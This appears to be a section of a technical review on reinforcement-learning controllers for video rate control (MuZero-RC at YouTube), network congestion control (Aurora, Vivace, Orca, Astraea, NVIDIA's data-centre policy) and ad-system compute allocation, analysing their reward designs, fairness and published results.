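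During training, the program simulates 200 possible continuations before each frame, concentrating on the promising ones, and the third network learns to match the choices this search favours. The search would be too slow for everyday encoding, so MuZero-RC skipped it in the evaluation and used the QP with the highest probability.

### Turning an encoding into a win or a loss

MuZero-RC receives its reward after the last frame. The reward depends on the overshoot, which is the bitrate minus the target, and on the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), a measure of picture quality in decibels:

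PSNR = 10 log₁₀(255² ÷ mean squared error)

The error is the difference between the original and encoded pixel values. Mandhane and colleagues do not add the two measures together. They compare each encoding with the policy's own earlier encodings of the same video at the same target, a method they call self-competition:

1. The program encodes the video and measures its PSNR and overshoot.
2. It looks up running averages of both measures from earlier attempts.
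3. If the new encoding or the average is over the target, only overshoot counts. The reward is +1 if the new overshoot is no larger than the average, and −1 otherwise.
4. If neither is over the target, only quality counts. The reward is +1 if the new PSNR is at least the average, and −1 otherwise.
5. The program updates the averages, giving the newest result a weight of 90%.

Suppose past attempts at a clip averaged 35.8 dB and stayed within a target of 512 kbps. The policy now produces one of two encodings, X or Y. The table compares self-competition with subtracting a penalty for each kbps over the target.

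| Encoding | Bitrate (kbps) | PSNR (dB) | Score, penalty 0.01 | Score, penalty 0.02 | Self-competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 512 | 36.0 | 36.0 | 36.0 | +1 |
| Y | 612 | 37.5 | 36.5 | 35.5 | −1 |

With either penalty, a good enough picture can make up for exceeding the bit budget, but under self-competition Y would lose even if its picture were 10 dB better.

### Why one weight does not suit every video

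The usual Lagrangian form, PSNR − λ × (bitrate − target), also rewards the policy for bits it leaves unspent. The best policy therefore adds bits until one more kbps raises PSNR by only λ, and that point differs between videos. Suppose one clip gains 3 dB from every doubling of its bitrate and another gains 6 dB. If a is that gain, the best bitrate is

R = a ÷ (λ ln 2)

With λ = 0.01, this gives 433 kbps for the first clip and 866 kbps for the second. If the target for both is 512 kbps, the first leaves 15% of its budget unused and the second overshoots by 69%. To hit the target, λ would have to be about 0.0085 for the first and 0.017 for the second, and both values double if the target falls to 256 kbps.

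Mandhane and colleagues tested MuZero with a Lagrangian reward and found a similar pattern. About 25% of encodings overshot the target by more than 5% and about 74% undershot it by more than 5%, leaving under 1% within 5% of the target. The method needed 256% more bitrate than libvpx for the same PSNR. They had trouble getting it to train at all, so these results may partly reflect failed training.

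A penalty that applies only above the target, as in the 2020 work, does not reward the policy for leaving bits unspent. A large enough weight would keep every video within budget if the policy could predict the final size exactly. If it cannot, a heavy penalty encourages it to leave a safety margin. Mandhane and colleagues do not report testing MuZero with this kind of penalty, so their results do not show that self-competition beats a well-chosen fixed weight.

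They point out that self-competition is equivalent to a Lagrangian with λ = 1, which does not need tuning, once the problem is restated in terms of wins and losses. Quality counts only when neither the new encoding nor the average overshoots. The overshoot term is then zero, so the policy can never trade overshoot for quality.

### The size of a win and the moving standard

A gain of 0.01 dB earns the same reward as a gain of 2 dB. This stops videos with large swings in PSNR from dominating training, but it also hides large losses. If a policy change improves nine clips by 0.01 dB and worsens a tenth clip by 3 dB, the average reward is +0.8 while average PSNR falls by 0.29 dB.

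The win rate is a poor guide to progress because the standard changes quickly and an encoding that breaks the limit can still win. The newest result makes up 90% of the average, so if the average is 36.0 dB and one poor attempt scores 34.0, the average drops to 34.2. An attempt at 34.5 then wins, although it is well below the earlier average. If past attempts overshot the limit by 120 kbps on average, encoding Y, at 100 kbps over, would earn +1, the same as X.

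Pirnay, Göttl and colleagues (2023), in *Policy-Based Self-Competition for Planning Problems*, criticize such methods because the score to beat must be neither too easy nor too hard, and a single number contains little information about how to improve. They also object that a standard pooled across problems can punish the best possible solution to a hard problem. MuZero-RC avoids this by keeping separate averages for each video and target. In their own method, the program plans against the step-by-step choices of an earlier policy. It did better than versions without such an opponent on route planning and factory scheduling, but they did not test it on video.

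To keep a separate average for each pair of video and target, the program must encode every video several times at every target. Mandhane and colleagues trained on 20,000 videos at five targets, or 100,000 pairs, and generated 400 million frames. At 150 frames per video, that is about 27 attempts per pair. They acknowledge that the method may not scale to very large training sets.

### Results on test clips

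The evaluation used 3,062 five-second clips from a public collection of YouTube uploads, at the fairly low resolution of 480p. The baseline was libvpx's two-pass rate control. Mandhane and colleagues encoded each clip at nine target bitrates from 256 to 768 kbps and plotted PSNR against bitrate for each controller. The BD-rate is the average difference in bitrate between two of these curves at equal PSNR.

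The paper also tests a variant, Augmented MuZero-RC, because the original reward does not favor saving bits once the bitrate is under the target. The variant replaces PSNR in the comparison with PSNR − 0.005 × overshoot. Overshoot is negative below the target, so 100 unused kbps count as much as 0.5 dB of PSNR. This brings back a fixed tradeoff between bitrate and PSNR, but only for encodings within budget.

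| Controller | Bitrate saved at equal PSNR | Over target | Over by more than 5% | Within 5% of target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| libvpx | – | 64.00% | 6.13% | 71.34% |
| MuZero-RC | 4.72% | 20.34% | 2.04% | 84.14% |
| Augmented MuZero-RC | 6.28% | 16.10% | 2.25% | 70.12% |

The paper's headline saving of 6.28% comes from the augmented variant. Both versions kept to the budget much better than libvpx, but one still exceeded it in about a fifth of cases and the other in about a sixth. The reward ranks the limit above quality, which shapes what the policy learns, but MuZero-RC has no way to stop a bad encoding while it is under way. The feedback controller from 2020 could do that, with a small loss of efficiency.

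The size of the improvement also depends on the test. In the 2020 study, libvpx almost never went more than 8 kbps over its 512 kbps target, whereas in this one it overshot by more than 5% in 6% of cases. The two studies used different videos and ran the encoder at different speed settings.

### What PSNR misses

PSNR counts an error of a given size equally wherever it occurs, whether on a speaker's face or in the grass behind. Mandhane and colleagues also measured the savings with VMAF, a score that Netflix developed to predict how viewers rate a picture. At equal VMAF, MuZero-RC saved only 0.53% and the augmented variant 1.88%. Most of the gain measured with PSNR therefore disappears when measured with VMAF, probably because the reward contained only PSNR.

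VMAF also has problems on these clips. Wang, Inguva and Adsumilli (2019), who assembled the collection at Google, warn in *YouTube UGC Dataset for Video Compression Research* that PSNR and VMAF both assume a flawless original, while many uploads are already noisy or badly compressed. In one of their examples, compression removed some of the noise and the result looked much like the original, yet it scored poorly on both measures. A policy rewarded for PSNR would use bits to preserve such noise. The evaluation included no viewer ratings, so it doesn't show how much bitrate the policy saves at equal perceived quality.

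*YouTube video streaming now using A.I. that mastered chess and Go* (Kahn, 2022) reports a failure that appeared once MuZero was in use. Chenjie Gu, one of the DeepMind researchers, told Kahn that MuZero often gave too few bits to the slides in slideshow videos and too many to the transitions between them. Viewers want to read the slides and hardly notice the transitions. By Gu's account, YouTube's engineers fixed this with hard-coded rules for slideshows rather than a new reward.

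### On YouTube and afterwards

DeepMind's *MuZero's first step from research into the real world* (2022) reports an average bitrate reduction of 4% since the system's launch on "a portion of YouTube's live traffic". The announcement does not specify the quality measure, the number of videos or how often they exceeded their bit budget, so readers cannot check the 4% as they can the 6.28%. Anton Zhernov of DeepMind told Kahn that the system was in use on most, but not all, of YouTube's videos.

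Even so, this is much stronger evidence of production use than there is for the schedulers and autoscalers in earlier sections. One likely reason is that MuZero-RC trained on the real encoder, which behaves the same way in the laboratory as at YouTube. New videos may still differ from the training set, but training did not rely on a simulated network or cluster that could be inaccurate. A service can also check the size of an encoded video before anyone watches it and re-encode it with the old rule if necessary.

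A year later, Google DeepMind's *MuZero, AlphaZero, and AlphaDev* (2023) repeated the 4% figure and said MuZero now also helped decide how the encoder groups frames and which ones it uses as references. It claimed further savings but gave no number. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) still relies on the 2022 results. A header file published by Chromium shows that libvpx lets an outside program set the QP of each frame. The Alliance for Open Media (2025) has an experimental interface for outside rate control in its encoder for AV1, a newer format. A hand-written controller could use either interface, so neither confirms that MuZero-RC is still running.

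More recent research has returned to explicit weights and separate controls. In *Reinforced Rate Control for Neural Video Compression via Inter-Frame Rate–Distortion Awareness*, Cong, Shi and colleagues (2026) apply reinforcement learning to neural-network encoders. They report an average bitrate error of 1.20% and savings of up to 13.45%. Their preprint lists a weight on the bitrate term that rises in proportion to the frame number and jumps to 200 at the last frame, when the policy has no later frames to correct a mistake in.

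*Feedback-Driven Rate Control for Learned Video Compression* (2026) uses a conventional feedback loop to hold the target and divides bits between frames separately. *DQ-Ladder* (2026) trains a policy to choose the resolution and QP for each version of a video. It combines hand-picked reward weights with a rule that the predicted bitrate must not exceed the limit. Because the rule applies only to the prediction, an encoding that comes out larger than expected can still exceed the limit.

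## Setting sending rates on shared links

Congestion control is the task of choosing how fast each sender transmits, so that a shared network link stays busy without becoming overloaded. Extra traffic from one sender slows down every sender on the link, whereas an encoder that uses too many bits mainly hurts the viewers of that one video.

A sender splits its data into packets, and the receiver acknowledges each one that arrives. The round-trip time (RTT) is the time from sending a packet to receiving its acknowledgement. Congestion raises the RTT until the router's buffer is full, after which the router drops packets. A sender normally doesn't know the link's capacity or how many others are using it, so it has to infer a suitable rate from delays and missing acknowledgements.

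Suppose two senders share a 10 Mbps link at 5 Mbps each, and the first raises its rate to 6 Mbps. The link now receives 11 Mbps and delivers 10. If it drops packets from both in proportion to their rates, the first sender gets 5.45 Mbps and the second gets 4.55. The first sender's extra 0.45 Mbps comes from the second, and both now have longer delays and missing packets.

TCP, the protocol behind most Internet traffic, traditionally raises each sender's rate in equal steps and halves it after a loss. This evens out the shares without anyone measuring them. If the two senders start at 9 and 1 Mbps, a loss cuts them to 4.5 and 0.5. Each then adds 2.5 before the link is full again, reaching 7 and 3. After two more rounds of this, they are at 5.5 and 4.5. Cubic, the version of TCP that Linux uses by default, increases its rate along a curve but also backs off after a loss.

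This method wrongly treats every lost packet as a sign of congestion. Wireless links also lose packets at random, so a sender that slows down after every loss leaves capacity unused. Researchers hoped a learned policy could tell the two kinds of loss apart.

### Aurora

Jay, Rotman and colleagues (2018), in *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Perspective on Internet Congestion Control*, presented Aurora, the best-known attempt. Aurora divides time into short intervals and sets one sending rate for each. After an interval, it calculates three statistics:

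- the rate at which latency is rising or falling;
- the interval's average latency divided by the lowest average seen so far on the connection;
- the number of packets sent divided by the number acknowledged.

These are mostly ratios because absolute values, such as latency in milliseconds, differ between links for reasons unrelated to congestion. The policy is a small neural network with two hidden layers of 32 and 16 units. It receives the statistics for the most recent intervals and outputs a number a, which changes the previous rate x as follows:

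new rate = x × (1 + 0.025a) if a ≥ 0, or x ÷ (1 − 0.025a) if a < 0

An output of 1 therefore raises the rate by 2.5%, and an output of −1 lowers it by about the same proportion. The reward for each interval is

10 × throughput − 1000 × latency − 2000 × loss

with throughput in packets per second, latency in seconds and loss as a fraction of the packets sent. One percentage point of loss costs 20 points, as much as two packets per second of throughput, and 10 milliseconds of latency cost half that. The discount factor was 0.99. With a factor of zero, Aurora failed to learn a useful policy, because the queue that a high rate creates shows up only afterwards.

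Jay and colleagues trained the policy in a simulator with a single sender. The simulated links carried 100 to 500 packets per second (1.2 to 6 Mbps), had 50 to 500 milliseconds of latency and lost up to 5% of packets at random. They then tested it with real networking software over emulated links. It used nearly all the capacity of links from 1 to 128 Mbps, far wider than the training range, with much lower latency than Cubic. It also maintained its throughput at higher rates of random loss than in training. It did poorly on links with 1 millisecond of latency, where processing delays in the test machines were as large as the latency.

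On a link whose capacity changed every five seconds, Aurora nearly matched the throughput of BBR, Google's hand-designed alternative to Cubic, with significantly lower latency. Compared with Copa, another hand-designed method, Aurora had 4.2% higher throughput but 16% higher latency. In *Fair-Aurora*, a university course report, Mbrice and Liu (2026) reproduced one of the main results in a simplified simulator. On a link alternating between 20 and 40 Mbps, their version of Aurora used 93.8% of the capacity, compared with 65.5% for Cubic.

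Aurora had no competing traffic on its link in training or in the robustness tests. Jay and colleagues acknowledge that Aurora may treat other traffic unfairly. They also warn that a policy trained alongside TCP might learn to cause packet loss on purpose, because TCP would then slow down and free up capacity.

### What the reward leaves out

Aurora's published coefficients show that this warning is realistic. Suppose senders A and B share a link that carries 500 packets per second and has a buffer of 10 packets, both within Aurora's training range. B sends 250 packets per second throughout, while A tries different rates. Once the total exceeds 500, the buffer fills, which adds 0.02 seconds of delay, and the router drops packets from both in proportion. Leaving out the link's own latency, the rewards are:

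| A's rate (packets per second) | Packets lost | A's reward | B's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 0% | 2,500 | 2,500 |
| 300 | 9% | 2,525 | 2,071 |
| 500 | 33% | 2,647 | 980 |
| 1,000 | 60% | 2,780 | −220 |

A earns the most by sending at twice the capacity of the link, even though 60% of its packets never arrive. With a buffer of 100 packets, the extra delay would make a small overshoot reduce A's reward, but sending 1,000 packets per second would still earn A 2,600. A sender alone on the link gains nothing by exceeding the capacity, because doing so raises delay and loss without delivering more packets. The formula is therefore reasonable for the conditions in which Aurora trained. It fails when A can take capacity from another sender, because A's reward has no term for B.

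### Why a linear reward does not divide the link

Unfairness can arise even if the link never drops a packet. Let xᵢ be the rate of sender i and X the total rate of all senders. Each sender earns

a·xᵢ − d·q(X)

where a and d are positive constants and q(X) is the delay, which rises more and more steeply as total traffic grows. A sender has reached its best rate when a small change no longer helps:

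a − d·q′(X) = 0, so q′(X) = a ÷ d

This condition contains X but not xᵢ. It fixes how much traffic the senders produce together and does not affect how they divide it.

For example, if a = d = 1 and q(X) = X²/20, with rates in Mbps, the condition gives X = 10. If the senders transmit at 9 and 1, they score 4 and −4. If they transmit at 5 and 5, both score 0. In either case, a sender that raised or lowered its rate by 1 Mbps would lose 0.05, so both splits are stable, as is any other that adds up to 10. In practice the order of arrival may decide the split, because a sender that joins when another is already using 10 Mbps gains nothing by claiming a share.

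The total sending rate is also too high, because each sender's score includes the delay it suffers but not the delay it causes the other. If the two maximised their combined score, they would send a total of 5 Mbps and score 2.5 together, compared with 0 at a total of 10 Mbps.

Replacing a·xᵢ with a term that grows more slowly at higher rates, such as a·√xᵢ, settles the division. The condition becomes

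a ÷ (2√xᵢ) = d·q′(X)

The right-hand side is the same for every sender, and the left-hand side falls as xᵢ rises, so the condition holds at only one rate, which must be the same for all senders. With a = 4.47, the total is again 10 Mbps. If one sender is at 9 Mbps and the other at 1, a little extra speed raises the fast sender's reward by 0.75 per Mbps and the slow sender's by 2.24, while the added delay lowers each sender's reward by 1 per Mbps. The fast sender therefore slows down and the slow one speeds up until both reach 5 Mbps. Any concave function, meaning one whose slope keeps falling, has the same effect. The total is still too high because each sender ignores the delay it causes others.

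### PCC Vivace

Dong, Meng and colleagues (2018), in *PCC Vivace*, had already built a sender around a concave function. Vivace has no trained policy. It measures its score at nearby sending rates and moves in the direction that improves it, taking larger steps when the improvement is larger. The score, which they call utility, is

xᵗ − b·x·(rate of change of RTT) − c·x·(loss rate)

where x is the sending rate, t is between 0 and 1, and b and c set the penalties. They prove that any number of Vivace senders sharing one bottleneck converge to equal rates.

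Unlike in the simple model above, Vivace multiplies its penalties by the sender's own rate. If p(X) is the penalty per unit of traffic, the condition for the best rate is

t·xᵗ⁻¹ − p(X) − x·p′(X) = 0

For a given total X, the left-hand side falls as x rises, so again only one rate satisfies the equation. The last term contributes to this even if the first term isn't concave, because it penalizes a fast sender more than a slow one for making congestion worse.

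Dong and colleagues also show how to divide a link unequally. With a related utility function, each sender's loss coefficient should equal the link's capacity divided by that sender's intended rate. Splitting a 10 Mbps link into 9 and 1 Mbps therefore requires coefficients of 1.11 and 10. This method suits an operator who controls every sender. On the public Internet, anyone could lower their own coefficient to take a larger share.

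Another of their theorems concerns the tolerance for random loss that makes learned senders attractive. A sender that ignores random loss of up to 5% cannot treat loss below that level as a signal to slow down. In a simplified case with no delay penalty, 40 such senders settle at a loss rate of about 2.6%, and the rate approaches 5% as more join. Their experiments with TCP, BBR and an earlier version of Vivace showed a similar tradeoff. Aurora's tests with a lone sender could not have revealed it.

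Objectives are also easier to change in Vivace than in Aurora. Vivace calculates its utility while it runs, so an application can use new coefficients immediately. Aurora's coefficients affect only training, so a video game that needs low latency and a file transfer that needs high throughput would require separately trained policies. Jay and colleagues list handling different objectives as an open problem.

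### Learned senders beside each other and beside TCP

Mazilu, Giacomoni and Parisis (2025), in *Learning-Based vs Human-Derived Congestion Control*, ran the most thorough independent comparison, with 6,270 traffic flows over 404 hours. A flow is one continuous stream of data from a sender to a receiver. They used the developers' own trained models and real networking software on emulated links. Besides Vivace, they tested three systems based on reinforcement learning:

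- Orca, which adjusts the decisions of Cubic;
- Sage, which learned from recordings of existing congestion-control methods;
- Astraea, whose reward includes fairness and whose training involved several senders at once.

They left out Aurora, which had performed poorly in their earlier study, particularly when several flows competed.

The results depend heavily on buffer size. The small, medium and large buffers held 0.2, 1 and 4 times the amount of data needed to fill the path. In the table, "base RTT" means the round-trip time when the network is empty.

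| Sender | Beside itself, equal base RTTs | Beside itself, unequal base RTTs | Beside Cubic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orca | Worse than 2 to 1 with a medium buffer | Very unequal with medium and large buffers | Takes nearly everything with a small buffer |
| Sage | Mostly even | Less even than Cubic when one RTT exceeds 100 ms | Gives way with medium and large buffers |
| Astraea | Even within its training range | Even | Gives way with medium and large buffers |
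| Vivace | Even | Shorter RTT dominates | Gives way |
| BBRv3 (hand-designed) | Uneven with a large buffer | Depends on the buffer | Dominates with small and medium buffers |

Astraea's results support the idea that fairness has to be in the reward, but only within limits. Its training covered base RTTs up to about 140 milliseconds. In a test with four flows at 200 milliseconds, the first flow to start kept much more than its fair share of the bandwidth, although Astraea's developers had reported almost perfect fairness. Mazilu and colleagues found that the published test configuration had fair queueing switched on, and they believe this improved the results. A router with fair queueing serves each flow in turn, so the flows get equal shares whatever the senders do.

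Vivace flows with equal base RTTs got nearly equal rates, consistent with Vivace's equal-rate theorem. When base RTTs differed, the flow with the shorter RTT dominated, probably because Vivace measures and adjusts once per RTT, so that flow adjusted more often. Cubic has a similar bias. Astraea avoids it by making decisions at fixed intervals and using a fairness term that does not depend on RTT.

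When sharing a link with Cubic, the learned senders more often lost capacity than took it. Cubic fills the available buffer, which raises latency for every flow on the link. Astraea's reward penalises latency, so its policy slows down, and with a large buffer Cubic ends up with nearly the whole link. A small buffer adds little latency, so Astraea competes much harder. Against several Cubic flows, it got at least ten times as much bandwidth as the average Cubic flow, and Orca got close to 100 times as much. The same reward can therefore leave Astraea with far less or far more than its share, depending on the size of a buffer that the sender cannot observe. The problem isn't specific to learning, since the hand-designed BBRv3 also took two to three times as much as the average Cubic flow with small and medium buffers.

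The comparison gives little reason to prefer learned senders on changing networks. When capacity and base RTT both changed every ten seconds, Cubic and BBRv3 outperformed all four learning-based systems. Orca and Astraea measure congestion against the lowest RTT they have recorded, so they treat a longer route as a growing queue. The learned senders kept their advantage in tolerating random loss.

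### Adding a fairness penalty to Aurora

Mbrice and Liu tried to repair Aurora with small changes to its training. In their simulator, the original Aurora got 9.5 times as much throughput as a Cubic flow on the same link (3.03 Mbps against 0.32). But Cubic's throughput was on average only 24% lower than when it had the link to itself, which suggests that Cubic would have left much of the capacity idle anyway. This drop is therefore a better measure of the harm to Cubic than the ratio between the two flows.

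One change subtracted a penalty whenever the sender exceeded its estimated fair share. This worsened the results against Cubic, raising the ratio to 13 and Cubic's loss to 33%. Raising the loss coefficient from 2,000 to 8,000 lowered the ratio to 5.2 and Cubic's loss to 12%, perhaps because a sender that reacts strongly to loss behaves more like TCP.

The report measures fairness between flows running Aurora with Jain's fairness index, which is the square of the total rate divided by the product of the number of flows and the sum of their squared rates. For two flows, the index is 1 when they split the link evenly and 0.61 when they split it 9 to 1. Two unmodified Aurora flows averaged 0.901. The best modified version scored 0.876 when paired with an unmodified one. The version with the largest fairness penalty scored worst, at 0.638, taking 3.1 Mbps and leaving 0.4 Mbps for the other flow.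 Mbrice and Liu suggest that it learned to speed up while it was alone and then kept its share. They trained each version only once, however, so chance could explain some of these differences.

### Orca and formal verification

Orca keeps Cubic in charge from packet to packet. At longer intervals, a learned policy multiplies Cubic's congestion window, the amount of data that may be in transit at once, by 2²ᵃ, where a is between −1 and 1. The policy can therefore cut the window to a quarter or enlarge it fourfold. According to Yang, Saxena and colleagues (2024), in *C3*, its reward is based on

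(throughput − ζ × loss rate) ÷ delay

divided by the best value of throughput over delay seen so far, with ζ setting the weight of loss.

In the simple model, ignoring loss, this reward should produce equal shares, because a sender that maximises x ÷ D(X), where D is the delay, also maximises log x − log D(X), and the logarithm is concave. Orca's developers likewise argued that this part of the reward, together with Cubic's way of sharing, would make it fair. Measurements by Mazilu and colleagues contradict them. One likely reason is that the model assumes every sender knows the true delay, but an Orca flow that joins a busy link never observes the link's empty RTT, so it misjudges the congestion. With a medium buffer, Orca dominated Cubic if Orca started first but shared the link fairly evenly if Cubic did. Orca's reward also treats any delay up to a set multiple of the minimum as the minimum.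 Within that range, the reward rises in proportion to throughput, so the problem with a linear reward returns.

Yang and colleagues show that Orca can also fail on its own. In one test, Cubic computed a window of more than 100 packets to fill an almost empty link, but Orca's policy kept cutting it to below 50. To prevent this, they state that the policy should not increase the window when queueing delay has been high for several steps, or reduce it when delay has been low for several steps.

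Their verifier checks each rule for a whole range of inputs at once. It passes the range through the neural network layer by layer and calculates an interval that is certain to contain every possible output. If the interval lies within the permitted outputs, this proves that the policy obeys the rule for every input in the range. If it lies only partly within them, the verifier returns the fraction that does, which gives the learner a signal to improve on. The training reward is then

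(1 − λ) × Orca's reward + λ × verifier's score

with λ = 0.25 in the main tests. Yang and colleagues start from a constrained problem but fix the multiplier to make training practical, and they acknowledge that the policy may not satisfy the rule for every input.

The resulting policy provably obeyed the high-delay rule in 50 to 66% of time steps and the low-delay rule in 62 to 71%, rates 1.8 to 6.5 times Orca's. Its 95th percentile queueing delay was up to 78% lower than Orca's, with similar use of capacity. Another version had to keep the window within 1% when delay measurements were wrong by up to 5%. It provably did so in 44 to 70% of steps, compared with less than 5% for Orca.

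These rules don't address fairness, because each describes how one sender should respond to its own measurements. Fairness depends on how several senders behave together, so a policy could obey every rule and still starve another sender of bandwidth. Jury, a newer system that Mazilu and colleagues describe, handles fairness outside the neural network. The network takes only changes in RTT and loss as input and outputs a range of possible adjustments. A separate step then picks a point in that range according to how much of the link the flow appears to occupy. Jury's developers report that this works far outside the training conditions, but their code was not available for the independent comparison.

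### NVIDIA's data-centre controller

In a data centre, one organisation runs all the senders and can give them the same policy. *Reinforcement Learning for Datacenter Congestion Control* (Tessler, Shpigelman and colleagues, 2021) describes such a policy, developed at NVIDIA. It runs on each server's network card and controls every flow separately. It receives only the flow's current rate and round-trip time, and multiplies the rate by a number between 0.8 and 1.2 each time a new round-trip time measurement arrives.

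No flow can observe how much the others are sending, so the researchers could not put fairness into the reward directly. They chose a reward that each flow can calculate from its own measurements:

reward = −(target − (RTT ÷ base RTT) × √rate)²

The highest possible reward is 0, which a flow earns when (RTT ÷ base RTT) × √rate equals the target. If ρ is the RTT ratio, the best rate is

rate = (target ÷ ρ)²

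Flows with the same target and the same ratio therefore have the same best rate. If rates are fractions of the link's capacity, the target is 1, and two flows both measure a ratio of 2, their best rate is 0.25. A flow sending at 0.36 has a product of 2 × √0.36 = 1.2 and must slow down, while one sending at 0.16 has a product of 2 × √0.16 = 0.8 and must speed up.

The square root also lets one target work for any number of flows. Tessler and colleagues use an approximation in which the RTT ratio grows with √N when N flows share the link ideally. Each flow then sends at 1/N of the capacity, so the product √N × √(1/N) is always 1. A higher target uses more of the link's capacity but lengthens queues.

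Standard learning algorithms failed here because they explore by varying their actions at random, and with many flows doing so at once, none could settle on a rate. The NVIDIA researchers instead used a policy without randomness. Because they knew the formula for the reward, they could calculate whether a higher or lower rate would improve it, and adjusted the neural network accordingly.

### Unequal base delays

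According to the paper's fairness proposition, each of the N flows on a congested path settles at 1/N of the maximum rate. The proof assumes that all the flows measure the same RTT ratio. Tessler and colleagues justify this assumption by arguing that the time spent in the shared queue is far longer than the delay of an empty network.

That argument shows that the flows have similar RTTs, but the reward uses RTT divided by base RTT. Suppose the queue adds 10 microseconds (µs) for two flows with base RTTs of 10 and 20 µs. Their RTTs are 20 and 30 µs, so their ratios are 2 and 1.5. With a target of 1, the first flow's best rate is 0.25 and the second's is 0.44. A longer queue makes the difference larger:

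| Queueing delay (µs) | Ratio, base 10 µs | Ratio, base 20 µs | Second flow's best rate ÷ first's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 1.05 | 1.10 |
| 10 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.78 |
| 100 | 11 | 6 | 3.36 |

As the queue grows, the last column approaches 4, the square of the ratio between the base RTTs. So when base RTTs differ, longer queues make the assumption less accurate, even though long queues are supposed to justify it.

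The two flows would not stay at a queueing delay of 10 µs, because rates of 0.25 and 0.44 of capacity leave almost a third of the link unused. If the queue shrinks until the best rates add up to full capacity, the delay settles at about 5.8 µs, with the first flow at 40% and the second at 60%. This favours the more distant sender, whereas TCP usually favours the nearer one. The proposition applies only to flows with equal base RTTs, an assumption stated in its proof. In principle, a reward based on queueing delay (RTT minus base RTT) would avoid the problem, because both flows experience the same queue.

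### Tests and commercial use

Tessler and colleagues trained the policy with two, four and eight flows converging on one receiver, then tested it with up to 8,192 flows in a simulator that models the network cards in detail. The table compares the policy with DCQCN, a hand-written method that data centres already use. Fairness is the slowest flow's rate as a percentage of the fastest's.

| Flows | Capacity used, learned / DCQCN | Fairness, learned / DCQCN | Queueing delay in µs, learned / DCQCN |
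|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 92% / 100% | 95 / 56 | 8 / 11 |
| 1,024 | 90% / 100% | 70 / 50 | 15 / 13 |
| 4,096 | 91% / 95% | 44 / 65 | 26 / 12 |
| 8,192 | 92% / 95% | 29 / 64 | 42 / 12 |

The learned policy is fairer with 128 flows and much less fair with thousands. A measure that compares the slowest and fastest flows tends to worsen as the number of flows grows, but DCQCN's score did not fall in the same way. All this traffic passed through one switch, so base RTTs were probably similar, and differences between them are unlikely to explain the decline. The proposition describes flows that have all reached their highest reward, and a policy trained on at most eight flows may not reach that point with 8,192.

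The paper's stronger claim is that the policy avoided serious failure in every kind of test. Two other hand-written methods, HPCC and Swift, lost packets for long periods with the largest numbers of flows. DCQCN handled those loads but recovered too slowly after short bursts of traffic interrupted a long transfer. Aurora lost many packets even with 128 flows, although its designers did not intend it for this setting.

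The researchers also ran the policy on real network cards, after converting its calculations to 8-bit whole numbers and rewriting it in C. The cards had no hardware to speed up neural networks, so each decision took about 400 µs, compared with about 1 µs for the hand-written methods. With 2,000 flows, the policy used 72% of the capacity, the same as HPCC but less than DCQCN (78%) and Swift (83%). That is respectable for such a slow controller, but the published hardware results cover only capacity use, so they do not show whether the flows shared it equally.

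The abstract describes the algorithm as "being productized to replace heuristics in some of the largest datacenters". This is the only evidence of commercial use, and it refers to a plan by the company that would sell the product. The paper gives no measurements from a customer's data centre.

### Iroko's penalty on unequal shares

A central controller can measure fairness directly. *Iroko* (Ruffy, Przystupa and Beschastnikh, 2018) emulates a data centre where one policy receives data on the queues and traffic at every switch port and sets each server's maximum sending rate every half second. The reward is the total bandwidth in use, minus a penalty for long queues and minus the standard deviation of the servers' allocations. Splitting a link 90% to 10% between two servers gives a standard deviation of 0.4, compared with 0 for an even split, so the uneven split earns a lower reward even though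 it fills the link equally well.

This penalty discourages unequal splits without assuming anything about RTTs, but it does so even when an unequal split would be useful. If one server needs only 10% of the link and the other could use the rest, a 90–10 split would serve both, yet it scores no higher than a 50–50 split that leaves 40% of the link idle. The NVIDIA reward has no explicit term for inequality. It also uses local measurements, which helps in a fast-changing network because a flow can react without waiting for a central controller.

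In tests where two servers each tried to send 10 Mbps over a 10 Mbps link, all three learning algorithms earned more reward than one version of TCP and kept the queue short. None beat DCTCP, a version of TCP designed for data centres. On a larger network of 16 servers, the algorithm with the best results settled on very low sending rates. Ruffy and colleagues call for longer training and more tuning, but the reward may be partly responsible for the low rates. It multiplies the queue penalty by the number of network interfaces, so on a larger network the policy can earn a high reward by sending very little to keep the queues empty.

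## Dividing computing power among recommendation requests

When someone opens a shopping app, a recommender system picks a few products or ads from a very large pool in stages. Retrieval gathers candidates from several sources, pre-ranking shortens the list with a simple model, and ranking scores the rest with a more demanding one. Each stage can use more or less computation on a request, and using more usually leads to ads that earn more. But the number of servers is fixed while traffic rises and falls through the day, so at busy times the system can't process every request as thoroughly as possible.

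Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *RL-MPCA*, describe three ways to save computing that they used in the ad system of the Chinese delivery company Meituan: skip some retrieval sources, pass on a shorter list, or switch to a simpler model. Operators often set these with fixed rules based on stress tests, and the rules don't account for how much each request is likely to earn. *DCAF* (2020), which does not use reinforcement learning, instead treats the task as a knapsack problem, picking a processing level for each request to maximize total expected revenue within a computing budget. This kept business performance the same with 20% less computing.

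The case for reinforcement learning is that the stages depend on each other. If retrieval skips a source, the ranking model has different candidates to score, and running the compute-intensive model may no longer be worthwhile.

### MaRCA's cooperating agents

*MaRCA* (Jiang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) describes a system developed at the Chinese online retailer JD.com for choosing ads. Each stage has its own learned agent, because the stages run in different data centres with separate limits. Between them, the agents decide which retrieval sources to use, which optional modules to switch on and how many candidates to pass to the next stage.

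Each agent is a neural network that estimates the value of every option at its stage. It keeps a running summary of earlier observations because no stage has complete information. It also makes 20 parallel estimates, which it averages in live use. Another network, the mixer, combines the agents' values into one estimate of the revenue from the whole request.

The reward is the revenue itself, which the system observes only after the last stage. To assign credit to individual decisions, MaRCA multiplies each agent's reward by the variance in average revenue across that agent's options. Suppose average revenue is 2 cents with one retrieval source and 6 cents with another, while it is 3.9 cents without an optional module and 4.1 cents with it. The variances are 4 and 0.01, so the retrieval agent's reward is 400 times larger than the module agent's.

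The mixer's weights cannot be negative, so a higher value for one agent never lowers the total. If the computing power used by each option did not matter, each agent could pick its own best option and the combination would be the best overall. This no longer follows when computing power does matter, because the same gain in an agent's value can add much or little revenue, depending on the mixer. The published serving algorithm compares whole combinations of options. Jiang and colleagues also say that the agents can work in separate clusters without extra communication, but they do not explain how the agents could do this while the algorithm compares whole combinations.

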